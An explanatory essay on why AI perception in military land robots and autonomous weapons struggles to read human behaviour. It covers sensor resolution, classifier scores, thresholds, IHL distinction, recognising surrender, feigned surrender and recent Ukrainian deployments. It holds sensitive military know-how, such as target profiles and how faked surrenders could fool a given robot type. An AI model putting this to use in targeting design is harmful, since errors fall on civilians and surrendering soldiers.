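# How unpredictable human behaviour complicates AI perception and response in military land operations

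## What armed forces ask AI to recognise in people

Armies use artificial intelligence (AI) on land to find people in sensor data, to estimate what they are doing and, in some weapons, to trigger a strike. This is as much a legal problem as a technical one, because under international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, whether a person may lawfully be attacked often depends on their intent and the surrounding circumstances. Sensors record only appearance and movement, so software has to infer intent and circumstances from these. Such inferences are unreliable because people in a war zone run, hide, carry tools that look like weapons, change their minds and sometimes deceive.

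In an ordinary case, a flatbed tracked robot with a camera on a short mast stands at the edge of a field. Two hundred metres away, a man steps out of a farmhouse holding something long and thin and walks towards a shed. He may be a soldier with a rifle or the owner of the house with a spade. The camera's images go through a series of processing steps before any response. Some designs merge several steps into one model, but the order is usually much the same, and each step passes on less information than it received.

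### From the camera to a score

A camera produces perhaps thirty frames a second, each a grid of numbers. If a frame is 1,920 pixels wide and the lens covers 60 degrees, the frame spans 2 × 200 × tan 30°, or about 231 metres, at a distance of 200 metres, which leaves roughly 8 pixels per metre. A man at that distance is some 15 pixels tall, a 90-centimetre rifle is 7 or 8 pixels long, and a phone takes up about one pixel. A zoom lens with a 10-degree view raises the resolution to about 55 pixels per metre, enough to give the rifle a recognisable outline, but the frame then covers only 35 metres, and the man's family may be standing outside it. A thermal camera works at night because it records heat instead of visible light, so it does not record colour, and neither camera records what the man is shouting.

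A detector takes a single frame and produces a list of rectangles, each with a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1, such as "person, 0.94". The software drops every rectangle that scores below a cut-off set by the designers. The list also omits the surroundings, such as washing on the line or a child's bicycle by the door, which a human lookout would probably take into account at once.

A tracker then compares the rectangles from successive frames and joins those that overlap or look alike into a path with an identity number, a speed and a direction. It discards detections that fit no path. A path breaks when a wall hides the person, so if the man goes behind the shed and his brother comes out on the other side, the tracker may give the brother the man's number, along with whatever the software had already inferred about the man.

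Another model identifies the object in his hand by taking the patch of image around it and choosing from a fixed list of labels. A common design gives each label a raw score *z* and converts the scores into shares with the formula p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), where the sum runs over the whole list. The shares must add up to 1, so the result might be rifle 0.62, tool 0.30 and stick 0.08. If the list has no label for crutches, the model still divides the shares for a crutch among rifle, tool and stick, and its output doesn't show that the right label was missing.

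Activity recognition takes a second or two of the track and assigns it a label such as "walking", "crouching" or "aiming". Many systems first reduce the person to a stick figure of moving joints, which omits clothing and face. The clip is also too short to show what happened before or after. More important, the labels describe what a person is doing but not why. "Carrying" applies both to a man taking a spade to tend his potatoes and to a man taking one to dig in a mortar.

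Finally, the software combines these outputs into one score, sometimes with other data such as location or radio signals. If it averaged two of them, a man with an obvious rifle (0.9) in an unclear posture (0.5) would score 0.7, and so would a man with an unclear object (0.5) in an obvious aiming posture (0.9). Someone who receives only the 0.7 cannot tell the two cases apart. Real systems use more elaborate rules, but any rule that returns a single number loses this information.

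### Alert, recommendation or strike

The same score can lead to very different responses, depending on what designers and commanders choose. The mildest is an alert, in which a box appears around the man on an operator's screen and the operator checks for himself. The score can also feed a decision-support system, software that analyses data and advises a human, who decides whether to use force. In its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL and works to protect victims of war, lists the risks of such software as unreliability, unpredictability and human over-reliance on the output.

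The score can also help trigger a strike directly if it feeds an autonomous weapon system, which, once a person activates it, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, an ICRC position paper first published in October 2025, describes how this works. After activation, the system strikes whenever sensor readings match a target profile, which is a generalised set of readings, such as shape, heat or movement, that the system treats as a target. For the man at the farmhouse, the profile might be an upright human shape with a long object, inside a given area, with a score above 0.7. The commander who activated the system did not choose this man and will probably never know that he was the one who matched the profile.

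Under this definition, a drone is not an autonomous weapon system just because it steers itself or locks on to a target a human has already picked. An autonomous weapon system also need not contain any AI. The ICRC includes mines, whose only sensor may be a pressure plate and whose target profile is a weight.

Any system that classifies people as targets can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a protected person classified as a lawful target, and it may lead to the death of a farmer. A miss is a lawful target classified as protected or harmless, and it may lead to the deaths of soldiers the robot was supposed to cover. Raising the score required to classify someone as a target from 0.7 to 0.9 removes some false alarms but causes more misses, and lowering it does the reverse. No threshold eliminates both errors unless the scores separate the two groups perfectly.

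A model can raise a false alarm in the legal sense without malfunctioning. It may correctly report a man with a rifle, but he could be a farmer who keeps it for protection against looters, or a soldier too badly wounded to lift it. An engineer who checks the output against the image will mark it correct, but a strike would hit someone whom the law protects. Figures for how often a model finds rifles therefore do not measure how often it raises such false alarms.

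### What the law asks

The central rule is distinction, which allows a party to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Military objectives are objects that make an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage at the time. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Combatants gain protection when they are hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, capture or incapacity. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, requires parties to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt.

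None of these categories is directly visible. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He remains protected from attack if he means to sell them for his own gain, but if he means to help the other side, he is taking a direct part in hostilities and the base's defenders may attack him while he does it. The two thefts could look identical on camera. Protection can also begin or end within seconds. A soldier who was firing a moment ago gains it if he falls unconscious, or if he lays down his weapon and makes clear that he is surrendering.

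Timing is a particular problem for autonomous weapon systems because the last human judgement comes at activation and the strike comes later. The ICRC holds that the attack begins at activation, so the user must judge in advance every strike that anyone or anything might trigger, across the whole area and for the whole time the system is active. It acknowledges that views differ on when an attack begins. The alternative view, that the attack begins only when a target matches the profile, is not clearly easier for users, because by definition no human is assessing anything at that moment.

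The ICRC concludes from this that the targets must be ones whose legal classification will probably stay the same between activation and strike, and that people seldom qualify, given "the infinite number of constellations of human movement and behaviour". The ICRC is advocating here as well as interpreting the law, because it wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons aimed at people. A defender of such weapons could point to a favourable case in which the weapon is active for only ten minutes, over a trench that a commander has good reason to believe holds only enemy soldiers. This answers the concern about civilians fairly well, but it is a much weaker answer for a soldier who is wounded during those ten minutes, because his legal classification may then change.

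### Why land is harder than sea or air

Most existing autonomous weapons don't need to interpret human behaviour because of what they target and where armed forces use them. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use them against incoming missiles and other projectiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and in almost all cases a human supervises in real time and can intervene. The standard example is a ship's close-in defence gun. Very few civilian objects approach a warship at the speed of a missile, so speed and direction are largely enough to identify a target and to distinguish it from civilian objects, as the law requires. Likewise, a military submarine differs from a merchant ship in sound and shape.

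Land targets have far fewer distinctive features for the profile to match. A tank is a military objective by its nature and looks like one, but a utility truck that soldiers have borrowed is a military objective only while they use it. The ICRC points out that a weapon set to strike such trucks may well strike similar ones full of fleeing civilians. People are even harder to tell apart. Fighters and residents have the same body shape and temperature, walk at the same speed, and in many wars wear the same clothes. They also share the same streets, since much land fighting takes place in towns and on farms.

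Cover shortens the time available to observe someone. If the farmhouse and the shed are ten metres apart, a man walking at 1.4 metres per second is in view for about seven seconds. That yields about two hundred frames, but they all show the same short walk, and what would settle his status may have happened indoors an hour earlier. An infantry patrol in the same field could shout a question, wait, or go round the back. A robot has fewer options. *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, a September 2026 Reuters report from a visit to a Ukrainian robot unit, published in The Jerusalem Post, found that ground robots struggle with physical obstacles and cannot clear a building or a trench as an infantry team can.

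The anti-personnel mine is the one large precedent for autonomous weapons directed at people on land. Armies used mines with far fewer restrictions than they place on ship defences, and the humanitarian consequences led many states to prohibit anti-personnel mines by treaty in 1997. A camera with a trained model discriminates better than a pressure plate, but it is harder to establish how much better it makes the distinctions that IHL requires.

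### What is in use in late 2026

Ukraine has the best-documented fleet of ground robots, but its mission counts need careful reading because they come from its Defence Ministry, a party to the war. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports the ministry's 2026 counts of 7,511 missions in January, 14,059 in May and 25,143 in August. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) gives the ministry's October count as 31,398. Units have a reason to overcount, because each successful mission they log in Delta, the army's battlefield software, earns points that buy equipment. Specialists from Brave1, a Ukrainian defence innovation cluster, check the results.

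These missions are overwhelmingly for supply and evacuation, not combat. Farrell describes the vast majority as simple supply runs. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*, which puts November's total at 31,769, describes all 203,019 missions since January as logistics and evacuation. The robots bring ammunition, food and water forward and carry the wounded back, across ground where Russian drones make it very dangerous for people to move. As of September, UNITED24 Media mentioned only "dozens" of assaults, against more than 111,000 missions of all kinds. That figure may be low, since the deputy commander of the unit that Reuters visited spoke of operations virtually every day. Even so, the monthly totals measure how far robots have replaced trucks and stretcher-bearers, and give almost no information about machines that choose whom to shoot.

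In these accounts, people operate ground robots in combat from a distance. The Reuters journalists watched operators in a command centre in the Kharkiv region use handheld controllers to fire a robot's machine gun into a tree line. Noone (2026), in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line*, describes how a five-man Russian squad was killed north of Dobropillya in Donetsk region. Drone operators controlled three aircraft and two ground robots, each robot carrying a large-calibre machine gun. Remote control keeps a human in the decision, but without a soldier's ordinary view of the scene. The Kharkiv operators were working from a black-and-white video feed, so they too lacked any detail the camera did not capture.

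The assault by 28 armed robots, reported on 6 November 2026, is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The detailed claim comes from Russian Telegram channels. According to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*, the channels said Ukraine's Third Army Corps sent two robots with automatic grenade launchers, eighteen with two anti-tank launchers each, and eight loaded with explosives to detonate at Russian positions. They also said Russian forces repelled the attack. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026), published by the Ukrainian outlet Euromaidan Press, also reports that the Russian drones won.

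Defense Express calls the weapon carriers remotely operated but is less clear about how the eight explosive robots were meant to navigate. The Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал, in *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026) ("the first assault in history using only robots"), says the attackers suffered no casualties because the vehicles were remotely controlled. None of these accounts describes a robot selecting its own target, and "no soldiers" meant that no soldiers were on the spot.

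Aerial drones over the same battlefield are further along. *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) reports that both Russia and Ukraine have deployed drones that use AI to recognise targets, navigate and guide themselves to targets. McAuliffe, who studies weapons technology, does not think fully autonomous drones dominate the battlefield yet, but considers a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of them plausible within a few years. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027. It is hard to say how many of today's drones already count as autonomous weapon systems, because the phrase "AI-powered drone" covers some that do and some that don't. A drone that recognises a target and strikes it unprompted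 meets the definition, but one that only guides itself to a target a pilot has marked does not.

The main reason to expect ground robots to become autonomous is that their radio links can be jammed. Ukraine's robots depend on Starlink satellite terminals, which are harder to jam than ordinary radio, but Russia is working with China on ways to block them. Robert Tollast, a land-warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told Noone that he expects the Ukrainians to work hard on full autonomy to get round jamming, and probably to "crack the problem at scale". For now, mud is part of the obstacle, because even robots with the latest machine vision have trouble crossing the churned-up ground between the lines.

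## How soldiers surrender and what a machine can see of it

When a man climbs out of a trench with his hands up, the operator of a remotely controlled ground robot can see him through its camera. If jamming cuts the link and the robot fights on alone, its software has to recognise that he is surrendering, or the robot may kill someone the law protects. Soldiers have no single agreed way to surrender, which makes this harder. Surrender should otherwise be one of the easier kinds of behaviour for a machine to recognise, because a surrendering soldier badly wants the enemy to understand him and the law requires him to make his intention clear.

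### What counts as surrender

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone who is hors de combat. A soldier who is neither captured nor incapacitated qualifies if he "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. The article protects anyone the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as hors de combat, so an attacker cannot excuse himself merely by saying that he did not notice.

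The treaty does not list the acts that express this intention. Buchan (2018), in *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law*, found that military manuals generally do not specify the conditions either, and derived a three-question test from state practice. Has the person performed a positive act that clearly shows he no longer intends to fight? Is it reasonable, in the circumstances, to expect the opposing force to notice? Has he submitted unconditionally to his captor's authority?

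Because surrender requires a positive act, soldiers who merely stop firing or run away have not surrendered. When critics objected to US attacks on retreating Iraqi troops near the Kuwaiti border in 1991, the US Defense Department cited the Chosin Reservoir in Korea, where outnumbered American and British troops defeated two Chinese armies while withdrawing in 1950. Buchan finds that states generally agree that retreat is not surrender.

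In the same war, American tanks fitted with plough blades filled in Iraqi trenches and buried soldiers who had tried to surrender. The department argued in its report that a man who fights until the last possible moment takes the risk that nobody will see or understand his surrender in time. Buchan accepts that the test is what an attacker can reasonably notice, but adds that a commander who has the time must use the equipment at hand, such as night-vision goggles or good binoculars, to check whether the enemy is surrendering. That equipment would presumably include a robot's zoom lens.

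A soldier who surrenders must keep submitting after the first gesture, and can lose his protection if he refuses a reasonable order to kneel or stand still. Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute (2023) adopt Buchan's test and divide surrender into stages in *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, written for DCAF, a Geneva centre that advises states on governing their security forces. In an attempted surrender, the other side stops shooting at those who signal but keeps its guns on them. It then processes the surrender by ordering them to approach slowly, restraining them and searching them. The surrender is complete once the captors are satisfied that it is genuine and unconditional and that the prisoners are no longer a threat. Most of this is an exchange in which one side signals, the other gives orders and the first obeys, and a machine that only watches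 cannot give those orders.

Most robots cannot take prisoners either, and lawyers disagree about whether that matters. Under the US manual, an offer of surrender takes effect only if the other side can feasibly accept it. The manual gives the example of an anti-aircraft crew who fire at one plane and raise their hands seconds before a second plane attacks. The second pilot cannot feasibly land to capture them. Jasutis and colleagues reject this condition because Article 41 protects a soldier from the moment he clearly expresses his intention to surrender. Buchan likewise points out that the rule requires an attacker to stop attacking, but not to detain the soldier. On that reading, an army that uses a robot that cannot take prisoners must still ensure that the robot does not fire on soldiers who surrender.

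Recognising an attempt to surrender does not ensure the right response, as an incident from the Iraq war shows. According to US military logs that WikiLeaks published in 2010, the crew of an Apache helicopter radioed that two insurgents had got out of their truck and wanted to surrender. A military lawyer advised that they could not surrender to an aircraft and were still valid targets, and the crew killed them. Adam Roberts, a scholar of the laws of war, called the advice "dogmatic and wrong", and Buchan agrees. A machine could recognise the gesture, as the crew did, and still kill the men if its designers had written the lawyer's rule into it.

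### No single agreed signal

The sign of surrender with the widest support in military manuals is laying down one's weapon and raising one's hands, but even its details vary. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol says that a soldier taken by surprise may raise his arms in surrender while still carrying weapons. In *Korbely v. Hungary* (2008), which Jasutis and colleagues discuss, the European Court of Human Rights likewise treated raised hands as the minimum. It found that an insurgent in the Hungarian uprising of 1956 had not surrendered, because he had hidden a pistol, quarrelled with an officer and then drawn the pistol.

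Military manuals disagree about what a white flag means. Those of Belgium, Cameroon, France and the Dominican Republic treat it as a sign of surrender. The United States says that it signals a wish to negotiate and has no other legal meaning, and Canada and Côte d'Ivoire say that it does not necessarily express surrender. The British manual says that in law the flag means only a wish to communicate, but that in practice it has come to indicate surrender when individual soldiers or a small party show it during fighting.

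At Goose Green in the Falklands in 1982, some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag. A British lieutenant and two soldiers went forward to accept what they took for a surrender, and Argentine fire killed all three. The incident is disputed, but apparently one group of Argentines wanted to surrender and another did not, and those who fired may not have known about the flag. The lesson in the US Army's legal handbook, which Buchan quotes, is that whoever raises the flag has to come forward.

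A model can easily learn to detect a white cloth on a stick, but the image does not show whether the flag means surrender or a wish to talk. The system might cautiously hold its fire in either case, but the two meanings differ in who has stopped fighting. If the position has surrendered, everyone in the trench may be hors de combat, whereas if the flag means a wish to talk, the men behind the flag-bearer are still combatants.

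### The argument that machines will fail

Critics of autonomous weapons often run several points about surrender together. Set out separately, they come to this:

1. A soldier surrenders by making an intention visible to the enemy.
2. The signs that make it visible vary with the context.
3. Sensors record the signs, but not the intention and only a little of the context.
4. Similar movements can carry opposite meanings.
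5. Therefore a machine that works from sensor readings cannot reliably tell who is surrendering.

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Sparrow (2015) gives the fullest account of the intention to surrender, dividing it into three. A surrendering soldier intends to stop fighting and place himself under the enemy's control, to signal this so that the enemy perceives it, and to signal it so plainly that an enemy who failed to perceive it would be negligent or unreasonable. Sparrow includes the third intention because surrender is what philosophers of language call a performative, an act carried out by declaring it, as one makes a promise by saying "I promise". A soldier stops being a legitimate target by sincerely giving the signal, not by privately wishing to stop fighting.

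Nobody has standardised the signs of surrender, so they vary between countries and between kinds of unit. Sparrow notes that two armies may go into battle with different understandings of the conventions. He therefore treats recognising surrender as recognising an intention, with the gesture as evidence for it.

A sensor records less of the gesture as distance increases. At 200 metres, the 60-degree lens described earlier shows a man about 15 pixels tall. Arms raised 60 centimetres above his head add about 5 pixels to that height, and each arm is less than one pixel wide. With the 10-degree lens, the arms extend about 33 pixels above his head and are 5 or 6 pixels wide, which is plenty to show the gesture, but only if he is inside the lens's narrow view. Images from either lens also leave out anything he shouts, such as "don't shoot".

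The ICRC compares a soldier laying down his weapon and raising his hands with one about to shoulder a weapon and attack. The two movements have opposite meanings and look quite different to a person nearby. But if software reduces each man to a stick figure and looks at one second of movement, both clips show the wrists rising from around the waist to around the head. The difference is whether the rifle rises with the hands, and the stick figure has no rifle. Software that tracks the rifle separately can tell the two men apart, provided that grass or the man's own body does not hide it as the hands rise.

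Even a perfect image cannot always show whether the law protects someone from attack. The law protects an airman who parachutes from an aircraft in distress, and once he lands in enemy territory he must have a chance to surrender. It does not protect paratroopers descending to attack, although they look the same in the air. A machine can tell them apart only if it knows what happened to the aircraft.

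As it stands, the argument would also rule out humans recognising surrender, because a human lookout too receives only light and sound, never the intention itself. Yet soldiers do take prisoners. The argument needs a further premise, that people can work out the intention from the signs and the context and that machines cannot. The ICRC asserts this outright, saying that only humans can reliably assess the context. Sparrow is more careful. He sees no reason in principle why a sufficiently sophisticated machine could not do it, but thinks that evolution has given people a powerful ability to read one another's intentions, and that machines would struggle to match it for perhaps several decades.

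That is a forecast, and part of it is out of date. In 2015 Sparrow wrote that reliable real-time object recognition from a moving system was beyond the best computer vision. Drones over Ukraine now use AI to recognise targets. Finding a soldier in an image is therefore less of an obstacle than it was, but a drone that can do this may still be unable to interpret his gestures.

### The reply that a clear sign is enough

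In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2026) rejects the critics' starting assumption that a weapon would have to attribute mental states to soldiers, because the law does not require this. Article 41 protects a soldier who clearly expresses his intention, so he must make it clear, and his enemy has no duty to guess. The accepted gestures also make it hard to keep fighting, since a soldier who has put down his rifle and raised his hands cannot easily shoot. Wood therefore argues that a machine only has to detect a visible pattern, and that machines can do this reliably.

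This is legally correct, and Sparrow's own analysis partly supports it. An intention to signal surrender so plainly that only a negligent enemy could miss it closely matches the treaty's protection of anyone the attacker should recognise as hors de combat. If the soldier signals that plainly, the weapon does not need to infer his intention.

A short list of gestures may not be enough to identify surrender. A soldier has to express surrender "clearly", which has to mean clear to a reasonable observer in the circumstances, and that observer takes the circumstances into account. Particular cases make it easier to judge how well a pattern detector can recognise surrender without that context.

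Suppose a soldier comes round the corner of a barn, meets a robot ten metres away and throws up his hands with his rifle still hanging from its strap. The commentary on the Protocol covers him, because a surprised man may surrender while still carrying his weapon. A program that required both raised hands and a discarded weapon would classify him as a lawful target, which is a false alarm. Wood could answer that the program should check where the man's hands are instead of whether he has a rifle. That would work in this case at ten metres, but it would also spare some soldiers who raise their arms to climb a wall or signal to their own side, so the army would have to accept more misses.

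Surrender is harder to handle when only some members of a group give up. Jasutis and colleagues set an exercise in which several enemy soldiers 50 metres away shout that they surrender, leave their trench, lay down their weapons and raise their hands, while others keep shooting. They conclude that the men who signalled are hors de combat and that the fight continues against the rest. Software would therefore have to record each man's status separately and keep it matched to him. If the tracker mixed up two identity numbers, it could record a man with his hands up as the one still firing beside him. Even with perfect tracking, he could be harmed, because a grenade launcher cannot hit one man in a trench without endangering those nearby, and the law permits incidental harm to surrendered soldiers from an attack on lawful targets if that harm is not excessive.

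In another exercise by Jasutis and colleagues, 40 soldiers put down their weapons 200 metres from their captors and walk towards them. At 50 metres, 20 of them begin to run. They may be attacking, or they may be running from their own army's fire. Jasutis and colleagues say it matters whether anyone had told them to walk slowly, which an image of them running cannot show. At 5 metres per second, they would reach their captors in ten seconds, so a human soldier would also have little time to decide.

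A crew surrendering from inside a vehicle makes almost no gesture that a detector could find. Jasutis and colleagues suggest that a tank commander might point the main gun away from the enemy and order the crew out. Until the crew appear, the only visible sign is the direction of the gun, but a tank also points its gun away from one enemy to aim at another. In his general defence of autonomous weapons, Wood argues that an anti-tank weapon can usually satisfy the principle of distinction by recognising the vehicle, without interpreting anyone's behaviour. But a weapon that relied only on recognising the vehicle could not detect that the crew had surrendered. Wood grants in a footnote that surrendering crews present additional challenges, but he does not think they are insurmountable.

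These cases raise the question of what an attacker should have noticed. When discussing wounded soldiers, Wood appeals to the rule that courts judge a commander on the information reasonably available at the time, so a pilot has to notice less than an infantryman clearing a trench. He also says, however, that a weapon's limitations excuse nobody and instead determine where commanders may use it. If "available" meant whatever a robot's camera happens to record, the rule could excuse a robot that misses a surrender because its camera is poor, and an army could reduce its duties by buying worse cameras.

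That brings Wood closer to his opponents than the debate suggests. The ICRC argues that using weapons that cannot recognise surrender against people may amount to denying quarter, the crime of fighting so that there are no survivors, especially if an army sends the weapons in swarms. Wood concedes that autonomous weapons arguably need at least minimal means of recognising who is hors de combat, unless commanders use them in a way that avoids the problem, such as for a single strike. The two sides still disagree about whether such means exist.

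### The South Korean sentry gun

As evidence, Wood writes in the main text that software can reliably recognise the laying down of arms and the raising of hands, and that some autonomous platforms already have this ability. Wood is more guarded in the supporting footnote, writing that certain South Korean defence systems "are claimed to have long been capable" of giving spoken warnings, demanding surrender and recognising several signs of it. Wood doesn't name a model there, but the best-known candidate is the SGR-A1, a stationary gun with cameras that Samsung Techwin developed for the border with North Korea.

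The two references for the claim, both from 2015, are a BBC feature and an essay from the Lawfare Institute, which publishes on national security law. Wood does not give the number of trials, the error rate, or the distance and lighting at which the guns recognised anyone. He also does not say whether the people were really surrendering or acting for a demonstration. No measured error rate for the SGR-A1 appears to be public. The evidence shows that people have said for years that these guns can recognise surrender, but not that the guns do so reliably.

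The results of even a successful test at the border would be hard to extend to other battlefields. A fixed gun covers the same strip of ground every day, in a zone closed to ordinary civilians. It can also order an intruder to put up his hands. The order provides the context for his response, so the software only has to check whether he obeyed. This sensible design restores some of the exchange that human captors rely on. A robot in an infantry assault would have a much harder task, because the men facing it may not hear its orders or understand the language.

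### Surrendering to drones and robots in Ukraine

Soldiers were surrendering to unmanned aircraft long before anyone proposed letting software handle surrenders. During the 1991 Gulf War, an American Pioneer drone was inspecting damage from naval bombardment on Faylaka Island, near Kuwait City, when several Iraqi soldiers signalled to it that they wanted to surrender. Coalition troops then landed and took them prisoner.

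Ukraine has set up a procedure for surrendering to a drone. Under a project called "I Want to Live", Ukrainian drones with loudspeakers fly over Russian positions and broadcast invitations to surrender. According to Jasutis and colleagues, a Russian soldier contacts a hotline, whose staff record his details and pass them to the military, and he receives instructions and coordinates. At the agreed place he waits for a drone, makes visual contact with it and raises his hands. The operator moves the drone up and down to show that he has understood, then flies it slowly ahead of the soldier until the soldier reaches Ukrainian troops. If the soldier loses sight of the drone, he has to wait for another.

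People interpret the gestures throughout. Jasutis and colleagues stress that Ukrainian operators, not artificial intelligence, fly the drones, and they leave open whether software could take over the interpretation. Software could probably interpret the gesture easily, because the soldier has already said he wants to surrender and raises his hands at a time and place that both sides expect. These arrangements remove almost all the uncertainty before the drone arrives. Software that worked well under these conditions would still be untested on a soldier who had called nobody and met a drone by chance.

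The project's spokesman reported 200 to 300 calls a day and, by January 2023, more than 4,000 requests to surrender, made by telephone and encrypted message. The figures come from one side in the war and do not show how many men completed the journey.

A much larger capture came in September 2026. *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, CNN, 2 October 2026) describes how Ukraine dropped robots behind Russian lines in the Donbas and sent in armoured carriers packed with explosives. According to Kyiv, the operation captured more than 250 soldiers. *Ukraine outfoxes Russia near Donetsk’s fortress belt* (Mukhina, 2026) identifies the carriers as Soviet BTR-60s that Ukraine had rebuilt as robots. The commander of the Third Army Corps said the Russians had already used up their reserves on a feint.

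The ground robots to which the 250 men surrendered were under remote control, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Ukraine-Krieg* (2026), a German newspaper report, so any gesture a soldier made to one of them would have reached a human operator. The men also had reasons to give up besides the robots. In a video the corps released, prisoners say that their supplies had run out and that they had eaten bark and grass and drunk from puddles. The newspaper notes that nobody could verify the footage independently, and prisoners filmed by their captors cannot speak freely. But their account fits that of the corps' chief of staff, who says in NV's *Over 250 Russian troops captured after units surrounded without food or water* (2026) that Ukrainian forces had encircled the units.

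It is unclear how these soldiers signalled their surrender, or whether any of them did so in front of a robot. The operation is evidence that remotely controlled machines can help to force a surrender, but not that software can recognise one.

### How reliable a machine would have to be

Human soldiers sometimes fail to recognise surrender too, so rejecting a machine for a single mistake would be unreasonable. Sparrow describes three standards an army might apply but does not choose between them.

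The most lenient standard compares the machine with soldiers in the field. Once it recognises surrender as well as they do, replacing them with machines causes no additional deaths among those who surrender, and once it does better, it saves lives. Sparrow thinks that anyone who judges the rules of war by their consequences should favour this standard, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin has defended it for targeting in general. Applying it requires knowing how often soldiers shoot people who are trying to surrender. That would be very hard to find out, because soldiers who do this have every reason not to report it and many of the witnesses are dead. The figure would also vary enormously, and a very poor machine would pass if it were compared with troops who rarely take prisoners. In Sri Lanka in 2001, according to the head of the army, few soldiers would risk taking a Tamil Tiger prisoner,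 because they feared faked surrenders.

A stricter standard is to compare the machine with soldiers who meet their moral duty to make every reasonable effort to find out whether the enemy has surrendered before attacking. Sparrow argues that those who ground the rules of war in duties to individuals should insist on at least this much, since an army owes a surrendering soldier no less when it sends a robot. For a machine, reasonable effort might mean zooming in, waiting for a few more seconds of video, or calling out an order and watching for the response. More might even be expected of a robot than of a soldier, who may die if he hesitates, because the robot's delay risks only equipment unless it is protecting people nearby.

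The strictest standard is near perfection. Soldiers have a duty never to attack someone who has surrendered, even if others forgive them for honest mistakes, and Sparrow sees no obvious upper limit to how well a machine might perform. He thinks this standard can be argued for but is the most contentious of the three. It would also take a lot of work to verify. If a machine misses a fraction *p* of surrenders, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100, testers would need 299 staged surrenders without a miss, and for 1 in 1,000 they would need 2,995. Those trials would have to include slung rifles, divided groups and half-open hatches in the proportions soldiers encounter, which are unknown.

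## Feigned surrender and other abuse of protected signs

Soldiers who feign surrender in order to shoot could deceive even a machine that recognised every raised hand. This tactic is perfidy, which means inviting an enemy's trust in a legal protection with intent to betray it. Infantry have always faced it, but software is more vulnerable because a good fake looks the same on camera as a real surrender, and an enemy who finds a trick that works on one robot can use it on every robot of that type.

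### What makes a deception perfidious

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. Under its definition, which the ICRC repeats in its glossary, a perfidious act invites the adversary's confidence and leads him to believe that the law protects him or requires him to protect someone else. An officer exploits the first belief if he calls an adversary out to talks under a promise of safety and then shoots him, and a soldier exploits the second if he raises his hands and then fires. The deceiver must also intend to betray that confidence, so a man who sincerely surrenders, then panics and grabs a rifle, commits a hostile act but not perfidy.

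Lawyers disagree about whether the ban extends to capture. According to the notes in *Perfidy and ruses of war*, from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, it may be lawful under the US military manual to invite such confidence in order to capture enemy personnel. The ICRC's study of customary law includes capture in the ban. The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, lists treacherous killing and wounding as war crimes but not treacherous capture.

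Most battlefield deception is lawful. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law explains that ruses of war are permitted as long as they break no other rule of IHL, and Article 37 lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. A plywood tank may persuade a pilot to waste a missile, but this is lawful because the pilot believes he is attacking a real tank, which has no legal protection from attack. The legality of a deception depends on whether it misleads the victim about legal protection, not on how many people it kills. A soldier who kills one man after pretending to surrender has broken the law, while an ambush from under camouflage nets may lawfully kill thirty.

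The law draws the line there for a practical reason. Sparrow writes that perfidy exploits the laws of war, and that if it became common, it would be unreasonable to expect the enemy to keep obeying them. Surrender works only if soldiers believe it is sincere, whereas armies can tolerate decoys such as plywood tanks indefinitely.

### Cases on either side of the line

Using a white flag to lure an enemy into the open is the standard example of perfidy, and Jackson, in *Perfidy in Non-International Armed Conflicts*, cites it alongside feigned wounds. Even in this case, the same flag and the same deaths may or may not amount to treachery, depending on who fired and what they knew. According to the US legal handbook that Buchan quotes, the Argentine conduct at Goose Green was arguably treacherous if the men who raised the flag also fired, but not if the shots came from others who did not know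 about the flag.

Feigned wounds work similarly. The Ukrainian Red Cross's *What Is Perfidy and Why Is It Prohibited under International Humanitarian Law?* gives the example of a fighter who pretends to be wounded and kills the person who comes to help. A soldier who pretends to be wounded until a patrol has passed, and then crawls back to his own side, uses the same deception but does not kill, injure or capture anyone by it.

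Asking a motionless man to say that he surrenders is an unreliable way to tell whether he is protected. *Report on the treatment of POWs* (2023), by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), describes how Ukrainian troops in Luhansk region in March 2022 surrounded fighters lying on the ground after an artillery strike and told them to say aloud that they surrendered. Only a few did. Survivors then heard shots and a soldier saying that "they would suffer more otherwise". Some of the silent men may have been dead or injured, and the law protects a man incapacitated by wounds whether or not he can answer.

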